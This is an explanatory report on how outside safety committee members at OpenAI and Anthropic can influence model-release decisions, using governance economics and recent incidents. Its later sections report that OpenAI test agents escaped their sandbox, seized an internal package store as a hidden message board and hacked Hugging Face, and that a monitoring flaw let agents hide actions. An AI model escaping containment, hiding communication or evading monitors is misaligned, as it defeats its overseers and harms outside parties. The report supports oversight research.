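# Whether safety committee members without operational roles can influence AI company risk decisions

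## Who sits on AI companies' safety committees, and how a model release is decided

Companies that build the most capable AI systems, known in the industry as frontier models, must decide whether each new model is safe enough to release. At OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, part-time outside directors and trustees with no management job at the company have a formal part in that decision or in choosing the people who make it.

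Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, was directing its machine learning department when OpenAI made him chair of its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in September 2024. The committee can delay the release of an OpenAI model until the company has dealt with safety concerns. Kolter doesn't manage OpenAI's researchers or set its schedule, and the company leaders who brief him on a launch are the same people whose launch he may have to delay. An outside member in that position may change what the company does, or may be a figurehead whose presence changes none of its decisions. Telling which requires knowing what kind of body the committee is and how far along a release is when its members get involved.

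### Managing and overseeing

A company's managers hire, spend, set deadlines and choose what to build, while its directors oversee them. According to the summary of corporate law that Anthropic published with its governance plan, the board selects and oversees the leadership team, especially the chief executive, and that team hires and manages everyone else. A director can therefore have great authority over a company but know little about its recent day-to-day work.

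A board can delegate some of its powers to a committee of its members. The SSC is one of these committees, so its power to delay a launch comes from the board. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) is less directly involved with the models. Its trustees elect a majority of the company's directors and leave the running of the company to the board and the managers. An advisory council gives opinions, which executives are free to ignore. A management safety group, such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, also advises, but it consists of employees. They usually know far more about a model than any director does, and they work for the people they advise.

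Even insiders write to these bodies as if they were much the same. In October 2026 Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, sent one letter to the SSC, the Safety Advisory Group and a Mission Advisory Council. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they wrote that all three "hold oversight responsibility for safety at OpenAI". Of the three, OpenAI has publicly given only the SSC authority to delay a launch.

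### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

When OpenAI's board formed the SSC on 28 May 2024, six of its nine members worked for the company (OpenAI, 2024). They were Sam Altman, the chief executive; Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist; and the heads of preparedness (Aleksander Madry), safety systems (Lilian Weng), alignment science (John Schulman) and security (Matt Knight). The other three, Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman, were outside directors. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board, where Altman also had a seat. Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, joined the committee in June as a fourth outside member.

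Its first job was a 90-day review of OpenAI's safety processes, and the resulting recommendations included independent governance. OpenAI announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that the SSC would become an independent oversight committee of the board, with Kolter as chair and D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as members. Altman, Taylor and the five technical heads were no longer members. The committee also gained powers. Company leaders would brief it on the safety evaluations for major releases, it would approve the framework that sets the criteria for a launch, and it could, "along with the full board", delay a launch. It was independent in the sense that none of its members had a job at OpenAI, but it remained part of the board.

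Since OpenAI reorganised its ownership in October 2025, a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, has controlled the business, OpenAI Group PBC. (A PBC, or public benefit corporation, is a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside stockholders' interests.) The SSC is now a committee of the Foundation's board, and according to the Foundation it governs safety and security practices across both organisations. Kolter, who chairs the committee, is a director only on the Foundation's board. Longterm Wiki's *OpenAI Foundation* confirmed against the company's announcement that he is a non-voting observer at OpenAI Group. Any power he has over the company that sells the models therefore comes through the Foundation's control of it.

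The committee's other members are harder to establish. Longterm Wiki confirmed from the October 2025 announcement that Nakasone was a Foundation director, but OpenAI did not list him there as a member of the SSC. The list of four members from September 2024 may therefore be out of date.

On 9 September 2026 the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano as a director. According to its notice, he is also, like Kolter, a non-voting observer at OpenAI Group. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) describes his role less exactly, as joining the boards of both OpenAI and its nonprofit. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on keeping advanced AI in line with human interests. He is also a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that evaluates frontier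 models. He kept that post but promised to stay out of all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations there.

Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, and added that these figures express his beliefs and do not come from a model. He called his appointment neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. He asked people to judge every developer by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify, which implies that his own presence on the committee should count only once it shows in what OpenAI does.

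### Anthropic's trust and its board committee

Anthropic has two bodies with outside members. The older is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic designed as a group of five trustees with no financial interest in the company. The first five were Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation, Kanika Bahl of Evidence Action, Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, Zach Robinson of Effective Ventures US, and Christiano, who has served on the outside bodies of both companies. Shah was the trust's first chair and still held the position in October 2026.

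The trustees act through a special class of shares. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company files before selling shares to the public, the trust has general authority to elect and remove a majority of the board. On most other shareholder votes, a company belonging to the seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes. The trust cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out; it would have to elect directors willing to do so.

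When Anthropic introduced the trust, it wrote that it did not expect the trustees to intervene in day-to-day decisions or ordinary commercial strategy, and that the board would make "the decisions of consequence". The trust was meant to give directors a reason to take catastrophic risk seriously. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that it looks like a good governance body but not like an AI safety body, which seems a fair description of the design. A trustee who thinks a model is too dangerous to release can warn the directors, and can later help to replace them, but does not vote on the launch.

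The newer body is a safety and risk committee of the board. A Reuters report on the share filing, carried by KSL, lists its members as Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell. Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors and a senior official in the first Trump administration, joined Anthropic's board in February 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Names Former Microsoft, GM Executive Liddell to Board* (2026). Both are outside members. The Reuters report does not describe the committee's power over model releases, so it is unclear whether the committee can delay one, as the SSC can.

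Meta's Oversight Board consists of outsiders who review some of the company's content policy decisions, and Meta has to follow their rulings. According to *Openai independent safety board stop model releases*, a copy of a 2024 news report on thevergetoday.pages.dev, none of them sits on Meta's board of directors. Their rulings concern what people may post on Meta's platforms, so they don't constrain the release of AI models. Google, Microsoft and xAI each have their own owners and boards, so the influence of outsiders there can't be inferred from OpenAI or Anthropic.

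### The steps before a release

A company's safety framework sets the rules for a release. It is a written policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* explains how these frameworks generally work. The company tests a model for dangerous abilities, such as copying itself or helping a novice make a biological weapon. The results determine the model's risk level, and if the level is too high, the company commits to holding the model back until it has adequate safeguards.

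In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its "AI Safety Level 3" protections, which it had never applied before, after evaluators found that the model might help novices build bioweapons. In 2023, Anthropic had promised to define Level 4 before it reached Level 3, but a revision in October 2024 changed how the levels worked. Anthropic told Obsolete that the 2023 version of its framework was "outdated". These frameworks are largely voluntary, and companies can change their own. An outside committee member with a say over the framework may therefore matter more than one who only checks a model against it at the end.

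OpenAI's most recent account of how it decides on releases is *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published after its agents breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, in July 2026. The account divides a model's life into three stages. In research, the company trains and tests the model in sandboxes (closed computing environments). In internal deployment, employees use it for practical work, and in external deployment, it reaches customers. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. OpenAI has held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it wanted more time to meet its safety standards.

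1. Staff test the model and its safeguards. OpenAI, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, argued in September 2026 that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run based on reinforcement learning (training by reward), which would bring the first check forward to well before release. No outside member has a seat at this step, though other outsiders now do have a way in. OpenAI has signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, organisations that study or test AI models, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists what their embedded evaluators may see: saved versions of a model from the middle of training, source code, monitoring systems, and discussions with the engineers responsible. They get access and can publish findings. ITPro mentions no say over the release.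 It is also unclear how OpenAI now organises its own testing. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026; OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*.

2. A management safety group looks at the results. OpenAI writes that its determinations "may" go to the Safety Advisory Group, which leaves open how many of them do. Anthropic set up an executive risk council, as it confirmed for NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*. Outside members have no place in such groups, and whatever the employees settle among themselves here will shape what a director later reads.

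3. Executives decide whether to go ahead. The best available description of this step at Anthropic is second-hand. By the account in Conservative Free Press' *Trillion-Dollar Gamble on AI Doom*, version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy leaves final approval to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who is also an employee.

4. Directors review the decision. At OpenAI this is where Kolter and Christiano come in: leaders brief the SSC on the safety evaluations, and the committee can hold the launch. The "may" in OpenAI's wording covers the SSC's oversight as well, so one can't assume that the committee examines each move from one stage to the next. At Anthropic, if the second-hand account is right, the board and the LTBT receive risk reports that the executives have already approved. Outside members could still object at that point, but they would be asking the chief executive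 to reverse a decision.

5. The company releases the model and watches how people use it. OpenAI said in 2024 that the SSC would go on receiving reports from this monitoring. The committee can ask for new safeguards on the strength of them, though by then customers have the model, and the power to delay its launch is of no further use.

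## How to tell a figurehead from a member with influence

An outside member influences a release if the company would have decided differently without that person. If it would have launched the same model on the same day, the member was a figurehead for that decision, however distinguished or conscientious. This test is hard to apply because nobody can observe what the company would otherwise have done. Every corporation has a board, so researchers can't compare corporations with and without one. Safety committees vary, but only a handful of companies build frontier models, and those companies differ in many other ways.

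The words "without that person" can make the test miss influence that members have together. Suppose all four members of a committee object to a launch and stop it, but any three of them would have been enough. No member passes the test alone, but the committee does. It therefore makes sense to apply the test to the committee first, and to one person only when a particular appointment is in question. For Christiano, the comparison would be with the Foundation's board as it stood before September 2026.

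### Refusals, changes and proposals never made

The committee may refuse a launch that executives propose, or delay or change it by asking for another month of testing or an extra safeguard. The committee can also influence decisions without acting, because executives who expect a refusal may drop a plan or add the safeguard themselves.

A safety committee that has never refused anything may be a figurehead, or executives may take it seriously enough not to propose plans it would reject. Refusals and delays leave evidence in minutes, emails and changed launch dates, but a plan that nobody proposed leaves nothing in the committee's files. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, warn that anyone who counts how often superiors overrule their subordinates must correct for this self-censorship. They also suggest looking at whom decisions benefit and whose favour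 people in the organisation seek. For a safety committee, one could ask whether project leaders consult its members months before a launch or send them slides in the last week.

Records can also overstate influence. OpenAI's hold on releasing GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence of the SSC's influence only if executives would otherwise have released the model.

A committee's lack of influence is clearer when the company doesn't consult it. Axon, which makes Tasers, had an AI ethics board of eleven members. According to *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023), nine of them resigned after Axon announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them. The board may have improved other products during its three years, but the prospect of its objections did not deter Axon from making that announcement.

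### Formal and real authority

Aghion and Tirole separate the right to make a decision (formal authority) from effective control over it (real authority). A superior can always overrule a subordinate, but she usually won't if the subordinate knows much more than she does and wants roughly the same things. One of their examples is a board of directors and its management.

In their model, applied to a safety committee, management and the committee face several options, such as releasing a model now, releasing it with more safeguards or offering it to fewer customers. At the start, neither knows which is best. The committee learns enough to judge for itself with probability E, and management does so with probability e. Raising either probability takes more effort.

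In a share E of cases, the committee has learned enough and chooses the option it prefers, whatever management proposes. In a share (1−E)e, only management has learned enough, and the committee approves its proposal because, in the model, an informed proposal is better for the committee than doing nothing. In the remaining (1−E)(1−e), neither knows enough to recommend anything and nothing happens.

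| | Committee's own view decides | Management's proposal decides | Neither knows enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| E = 0.1, e = 0.9 | 10% | 81% | 9% |
| E = 0.4, e = 0.9 | 40% | 54% | 6% |
| E = 0.4, e = 0.7 | 40% | 42% | 18% |

The first row resembles a committee of busy outsiders. The committee has the formal right to decide every case, but management's proposal determines the outcome in eight out of ten. In the second row, the committee is four times as likely to understand what it is deciding, but it still gets its way less often than management does.

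The third row accounts for management's reaction. Management benefits from researching the options only when the committee doesn't overrule it, so its return on effort is proportional to 1−E. When E rises from 0.1 to 0.4, that return falls by a third, and management puts less effort into finding the best option. If e drops to 0.7, the two sides have almost equal control, but the share of cases in which neither knows enough doubles from 9% to 18%.

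Whether the committee is better off depends on how closely its interests match management's. Let α be the value to the committee of management's favourite option, as a fraction of the value of its own favourite. The committee's average result is then E + (1−E)eα, before subtracting the burden of its own effort. Moving from the first row to the third raises that result from about 0.51 to 0.61 if α is 0.5, but lowers it from 0.83 to 0.78 if α is 0.9. The two rows are equal when α is about 0.77. Close scrutiny therefore helps the committee when interests diverge, but a committee that agrees with the executives on nearly everything may do harm by asking for more.

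This all assumes that scrutiny discourages effort, which may not be true in safety work. Aghion and Tirole contrast their model with ordinary monitoring, such as checks for tax evasion, where both sides know in advance what counts as wrong and more checking makes people behave better. A safety framework that lists the required tests makes skipping one a known wrong, so an attentive committee should lead to more testing. Looking for dangers that no one has yet listed is closer to the initiative that Aghion and Tirole describe, so scrutiny may discourage it. Schuett and colleagues raise a related concern that other teams will assess risks less thoroughly if they rely on an ethics board to do it.

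The model also explains why management might keep a committee ignorant. Let β be management's benefit from the committee's preferred option, as a fraction of its benefit from its own preferred option. If the committee can overrule management, management gains from sharing information that helps the committee investigate only if β is greater than e. With e at 0.9, the committee's choices would have to give management more than 90% of the benefit of its own preferred option. This condition becomes harder to meet as executives become better informed.

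Influence also depends on when a member gets involved. Aghion and Tirole remark that directors who wait for the documents usually have to approve them, and they show that urgent decisions get less thorough investigation. Outside directors at OpenAI and Anthropic come last in the review of a release, so they are in this position unless they start earlier on their own initiative.

Even the SSC's formal authority may be weaker than it seems. In *Informal Authority in Organizations*, Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999) argue that formal authority exists only at the top, because a boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision. On this view, the SSC can delay a launch only while the Foundation's board, which delegated that power, lets it do so.

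### Refusing without enough information

In Aghion and Tirole's model, an uninformed superior approves a proposal because, at worst, it gives her nothing. They note that this result depends on the payoffs they chose. But releasing an AI model that helps someone build a biological weapon is much worse than releasing nothing, so a safety committee that can't judge the risk has reason to refuse.

Let G be the gain from a safe release, L the loss from a harmful one, and q the chance that the release is harmful. Approving is worth (1−q)G − qL on average, and refusing is worth 0, so the committee should refuse when q is greater than G/(G+L). If G is 1 and L is 99, that threshold is 1%. At q = 2%, the expected gain is 0.98 and the expected loss is 1.98, so the committee should refuse even though the model is 98% likely to be safe.

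An ill-informed committee can gain real authority by withholding approval until it gets evidence it can check. In a variant that Aghion and Tirole sketch in a footnote, one option would harm the superior and she doesn't know which. She can then withhold approval until the subordinate shows her checkable evidence that rules the harmful option out. An AI safety committee would likewise need to refuse by default and have someone able to verify what management hands over, but it would not need to understand a model as well as its developers do. Structured safety documentation of the kind OpenAI proposed in September 2026 could serve as the evidence, and embedded evaluators might do some of the checking.

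In practice, a committee would find it hard to refuse by default. It has no independent way to know q, the chance of harm, and would base any estimate mostly on management's own tests. Careful people could put that chance at 0.1% or at 5%, on either side of the 1% limit.

Refusing also loses the company revenue, and a competitor may release a similar model anyway. If refusing would therefore prevent only half of the expected harm, the limit rises from 1% to about 2%.

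Much of the loss would fall on people outside the company. If the company bore only a tenth of it, executives who consider only the company's interests would weigh a gain of 1 against a loss of 9.9, and would launch at any risk below about 9%. At risks between 1% and 9%, they would want to launch and a committee acting for the public should refuse, even if both had read the same test results and agreed on every number. If the committee does refuse, it will probably never be able to prove that it was right, because the harm won't have happened, while everyone can see the lost sales.

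A delay is easier to justify than a refusal. Suppose waiting for better tests gives up a tenth of the gain and the tests would show for certain whether the model is safe. With the same G and L, waiting is better than launching whenever q is above about 0.1%. Real tests are seldom that conclusive, so the actual threshold is higher, but a committee still has good reason to ask for time in many cases where it couldn't justify a refusal.

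### The case that committees are for show

Doubts about outside overseers are much older than AI companies. In *Directors: Myth and Reality* (1971), Myles Mace reported that the typical board took no part in setting a company's objectives, strategies and policies. Henke's *Involving the Board of Directors in Strategic Planning* (1986) studied the boards of more than 225 US firms. Most of the chairmen said their boards weren't involved in strategic planning, but Henke found that in practice they were. This counts somewhat against Mace's picture. It also means that board members' accounts of their own influence are poor evidence and may understate it. Mintzberg's *The Board as Bee* is closer to Mace. It finds "more status than substance in what boards do" and allows them one limited role of real consequence, which is control.

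The sociologists Meyer and Rowan explain in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) why an organisation would keep a body that changes nothing. Organisations adopt the structures that society expects responsible ones to have, because this brings them legitimacy and money. A firm needs safety rules and a safety department to avoid charges of negligence, whether or not anyone enforces the rules. It may commission economic analyses that nobody reads, and if a plan fails, managers can point to them to show that they were prudent. A university that hires a Nobel Prize winner gains in reputation even if its teaching doesn't improve.

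Meyer and Rowan argue that following every ceremonial rule to the letter would make an organisation work badly, so organisations separate their formal structure from their daily work and keep inspection to a minimum. They call this decoupling, and expect it most where outsiders find the output hard to judge, as with schools. Outsiders also find it hard to judge an AI model's safety before release. A committee led by a respected professor would reassure customers and governments whether or not it ever changed a launch. A company therefore has a reason to set one up even if it would have no influence, but this doesn't show that any particular committee has none.

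The law can add to the temptation to set up a committee for show. Krawiec's 2003 law article, *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, examines the US practice of reducing a company's liability if it can show an "effective" internal compliance programme. She argues that a company can easily imitate the outward signs of such a programme, that courts find it hard to tell whether one works, and that growing evidence suggests these programmes don't deter misconduct. She writes that most managers are no doubt sincere. But sincere companies must build the same structures to avoid harsher treatment, so having a programme doesn't distinguish them from the others. The same holds for safety committees if a company gets credit merely for having one. Krawiec's evidence concerns conduct codes and compliance programmes, few of which resemble a group of outside directors with the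 power to hold up a product, so it is more useful for judging what a committee's existence proves than what a strong committee could do.

### What design can change

Schuett and colleagues start from the same failures and treat them largely as design problems. They define an ethics board as a collective body that promotes an organisation's ethical behaviour, a definition that covers groups of employees as well as outsiders. They identify five choices a company has to make.

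| Choice | Main options | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibilities | Advise directors, oversee releases, support risk assessments, review risk management, interpret ethics principles, hear whistleblowers | Whether members see a release before it happens |
| Legal structure | Separate body under contract, or a group inside the company | Independence, and ease of getting information |
| Membership | Appointment, removal, number, skills, hours, pay | Whether members have the time and security to object |
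| Decisions | Majority, quorum, who can call a meeting, binding or advisory | Whether an objection stops anything |
| Resources | Funding, information, outside experts | Whether members can learn enough to judge |

In Aghion and Tirole's terms, hours, skills and resources raise E, and binding decisions make it harder for the company to ignore what members conclude. Small procedural rules can matter as much. Schuett and colleagues point out that a board that can meet only at the company's request can't respond properly to an emergency, and that too high a quorum or majority requirement biases a board towards inaction. A committee that can't muster a quorum holds up a launch that needs its approval, but lets through a launch that goes ahead unless the committee objects. The SSC's power to delay a launch suggests that launches go ahead unless it objects.

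Schuett and colleagues think a separate body can make decisions that bind a company by contract, although the worst the company faces for breaking the contract is liability. They think it is very difficult, perhaps impossible, for a board inside the company to make binding decisions. In 2023, the only ethics board they knew of with binding powers was Meta's Oversight Board. The SSC fits neither description, since its members are outsiders but its power doesn't require a contract.

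The paper relies on argument and a few cases, and doesn't measure the effect of any design. Schuett and colleagues also expect many companies to oppose a board with binding powers, so the companies that accept one may be those whose executives would have listened anyway. Court orders partly avoid this selection problem, because management didn't choose the reform. In *Restructuring the Corporate Board of Directors*, Solomon (1978) studied Mattel, Northrop and Lockheed, which had to add outside directors and board committees under court order. He concluded that board reform was too simple a way to make managers accountable. Three cases can't settle the question, and adding seats and committees is a weaker reform than giving members information, time and binding powers.

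Schuett and colleagues concede that "merely having an ethics board is not sufficient" and that most of its value depends on whether its members are willing and able to pursue its mission. Willingness is harder to design for than ability. Terry College of Business' *Corporate board members feel their role is to support CEOs* reports that 50 corporate directors interviewed by a research team saw their job as backing the chief executive with advice and support. Researchers writing in Canadian Accountant, apparently about the same interviews, add that directors rarely try to vote down a management decision. Directors can be wrong about themselves, as Henke's chairmen show. But if these descriptions are roughly right, many experienced directors see their choice as either supporting the chief executive or replacing him. A safety committee needs members who would refuse a launch even when they want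 the chief executive to stay.

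## What committee members are told, and by whom

A director willing to refuse a launch still needs a reason to do so. Outside members get most of their information from the executives they oversee, who choose what goes into the briefing. Those executives also can't pass on problems their own staff haven't told them about. Executives' control over briefings shaped what OpenAI's board knew in 2022 and 2023, while gaps in what staff told executives probably mattered more in July 2026.

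### Why executives tell a strict board less

In *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, Adams and Ferreira (2007) modelled a board that advises the chief executive and monitors him. He decides how much to tell it. Sharing what he knows gets him better advice, but it also helps the board judge his project for itself and overrule him. A more independent board monitors harder, so he has more to lose by being open and may keep quiet. The board then does both jobs badly. Adams and Ferreira conclude that shareholders are sometimes better off with a board that is somewhat friendly to management.

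As a simplified example, suppose the chief executive is deciding whether to tell the board everything. Good advice is worth 2 to him, and being overruled is a loss of 10. Telling a friendly board everything raises the chance that it overrules him by 10 percentage points, an expected loss of 1, which is less than the advice is worth, so he tells it. Telling a strict board raises the chance by 40 points, an expected loss of 4, so he doesn't.

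Executives want little advice from a safety committee, whose job is oversight. In the example, the 2 shrinks towards zero, and even a mildly sceptical committee gives them a reason to hold back information. Friendlier members would get more information but be less likely to act on it. Adams and Ferreira also consider two-tier systems such as Germany's, where one board advises and another supervises. The argument for friendly supervisors is much weaker there, because the chief executive can get advice without giving his supervisors information they could use against him. A safety committee resembles the supervisory board, and it does better with rules that oblige management to disclose, or with sources that management doesn't control.

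Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010), in *When Are Outside Directors Effective?*, tested whether the value of outside directors depends on how easily they can inform themselves. Companies normally choose their own boards, so the study used a change that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 and subsequent stock exchange rules imposed on them. Listed companies had to fill their audit committees entirely with independent directors. Some already did so in 2000, while others had to bring in outsiders.

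One study measured how hard a company was to understand by how many stock analysts followed it, how much their profit forecasts differed, and how wrong those forecasts were. On average, adding outsiders made little difference to performance. Performance improved at companies that were easy to understand and got worse at those that were hard to understand.

The study measured shareholder returns, not safety, so a committee that cut profits by holding back a dangerous model would have counted as a failure. But if outsiders can do harm where information is hard to get, a frontier AI company is a bad place to rely on uninformed ones. Analysts forecast its revenue, but nobody publishes competing forecasts of whether its next model will break out of a test environment.

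### What OpenAI's board heard in 2022 and 2023

Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University, was one of the OpenAI directors who removed Sam Altman in November 2023, days before he returned. In May 2024 she said on the podcast *The TED AI Show* that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 release from Twitter, and that Altman hadn't told them he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. She also said that on several occasions he gave them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so they couldn't know how well those processes worked or what needed to change.

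Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, gives two more specific cases in *The Optimist* (2025), her biography of Altman. In the winter of 2022, Altman told the board that a joint safety board of OpenAI and Microsoft had approved three contested features of GPT-4. Toner asked for the paperwork and found that the safety board had approved only one. Around the same time, Microsoft began testing GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval. OpenAI's outside directors found out because an employee happened to stop one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting.

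By the autumn of 2023, the outside directors' main source was another insider. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, sent three of them a 52-page memo about Altman's conduct that would disappear after they read it. In an October 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, he said most of the material came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and conceded that he had relied on second-hand knowledge. Information that bypasses the chief executive can also be wrong, and part-time directors have few ways to check it.

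Altman has said he strongly disagrees with Toner's recollection. Bret Taylor, who became chair after Altman's return, responded to her by citing a review by the law firm WilmerHale. The review drew on dozens of interviews and more than 30,000 documents, and attributed Altman's dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI published only a summary of the review. Taylor and Larry Summers, another new director, wrote in The Economist that ChatGPT was a research project built on a model that had been available for more than eight months.

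That is a reasonable explanation of why nobody thought to tell the board about ChatGPT. It also means that executives alone judged what was important enough to report, and they left out what became the company's best-known product. Neither reply directly answers Toner's claim about the safety processes, the claim that matters most for a safety committee.

### Who knew what before the Hugging Face breach

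In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI published a technical report in August with enough dates to trace the warnings through the company. Many of the warnings concern Artifactory, a store of software packages that the agents were allowed to use and turned into a message board.

| Date in 2026 | Who knew | What they knew | What they did |
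|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team | An agent was using the message board, and there were cases of forbidden internet access | The report describes no response |
| 27 June | On-call staff | Agents in a hacking evaluation were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route into the network | Advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop |
| 5–6 July | Incident responders and the leaders above them | Agents had taken administrator control of Artifactory | Rebuilt it and closed the known gaps; hacking evaluations resumed on 7 July |
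| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer of Hugging Face | Someone had attacked Hugging Face | Asked whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19–20 July | Security responders | OpenAI's own agents were probably the attackers | Stopped the evaluation and told Hugging Face |

Executives received regular reports during the response that followed. The technical report does not give the date the SSC first heard about any of this. A spokesperson quoted in Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) said on 24 July that the SSC was overseeing the company's review, so the committee was probably involved within four days of the discovery. OpenAI later wrote, again without giving dates, that the investigation and repairs had gone through its usual safety governance, which it says includes the SSC and the Safety Advisory Group. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical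 of OpenAI's restructuring, points out that it is not public whether the committee knew of the earlier containment failures.

If the committee heard nothing before 20 July, that doesn't mean anyone hid information from it. According to OpenAI, on 5 and 6 July the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant. On-call staff had identified the board eight days earlier. A chief executive who passed on everything those leaders knew could not have told the committee about the board. In Adams and Ferreira's model, the chief executive withholds what he knows, but here the information stopped several levels below the chief executive.

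A part-time committee can't read every security alert, and the one on 27 June may have looked like many others. But a simple rule could require the company to tell the committee whenever an agent reaches the internet without permission. That rule would have applied in late May, more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The committee could then have asked why the tests were continuing, though it might still have accepted the answer.

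According to Not For Private Gain, Kolter testified in the Musk case that the SSC had often asked for more data before a final review, and that these requests had delayed models. Such requests work when members know that a review is coming. The model that drove the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so there may have been no review before which the SSC could ask for data.

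OpenAI has since written a new protocol for such incidents. It will define which behaviour staff must escalate and who can stop an experiment. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false, they should pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. As the report describes it, the protocol does not require anyone to tell the SSC.

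Outsiders know least about the weeks in which the committee could have helped. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to analyse only the events of 7 to 13 July. Their 91-page analysis therefore doesn't cover the decisions of May and June. Mowshowitz (2026) objected in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that the company's own report contains essentially none of its employees' reasoning. The report doesn't explain why on-call staff let the evaluation continue.

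There were other incidents besides Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and refused to give details of them all. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address such behaviour (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). If the number is roughly right, the obvious question for the SSC is how many of these incidents it heard about at the time.

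### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators could inform a committee without relying on executives. On 12 September 2026, after Anthropic had pledged to give such evaluators access like an employee's, Altman promised the same at OpenAI. Six days later, more than 100 experts signed an open letter organised by the AI Evaluator Forum. According to International Business Times' *More Than 100 AI Experts Sign a Letter* (2026), their minimum conditions were genuine independence, deep access to frontier systems, and protection from retaliation for unfavourable findings.

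In earlier trials, access had helped outside researchers find flaws. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each placed one researcher at OpenAI to study the system that monitors its agents. They found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI told them it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this.

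The agreements OpenAI announced on 16 November are broader than that trial but much narrower than Altman's promise. Mowshowitz collects the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Evaluator | What it will study | Notable limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof to publish what employees tell it |
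| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; can't publish results on models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Writes mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

The evaluators can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance, and none of them can read Slack, the company's internal messaging system. The critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) consider this far short of an employee's access. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. OpenAI may remove confidential material from Apollo's reports, but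 not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also won the useful right to explain publicly how the removals affect its conclusions.

METR had asked to analyse internal incidents, using Hugging Face as its example, but the November agreement doesn't include such analysis. Mowshowitz adds that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. An evaluator working under these terms might discover that a model misbehaves, but probably wouldn't discover that staff had seen the misbehaviour a month earlier and carried on.

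In the summer trial, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive passages. Such cuts are usually meant to keep company secrets from rivals, but directors must already keep those secrets. The SSC could therefore ask for every evaluator's full report and meet the evaluators without executives present. It is unclear whether it does either. Both steps would take OpenAI little effort and help the committee more than a longer public summary would.

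The evaluators also depend on the company. OpenAI chose them, agreed on the scope with each, and can decline to renew. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. A committee that could choose at least one evaluator and set its questions would depend less on management's choices.

### Internal audit

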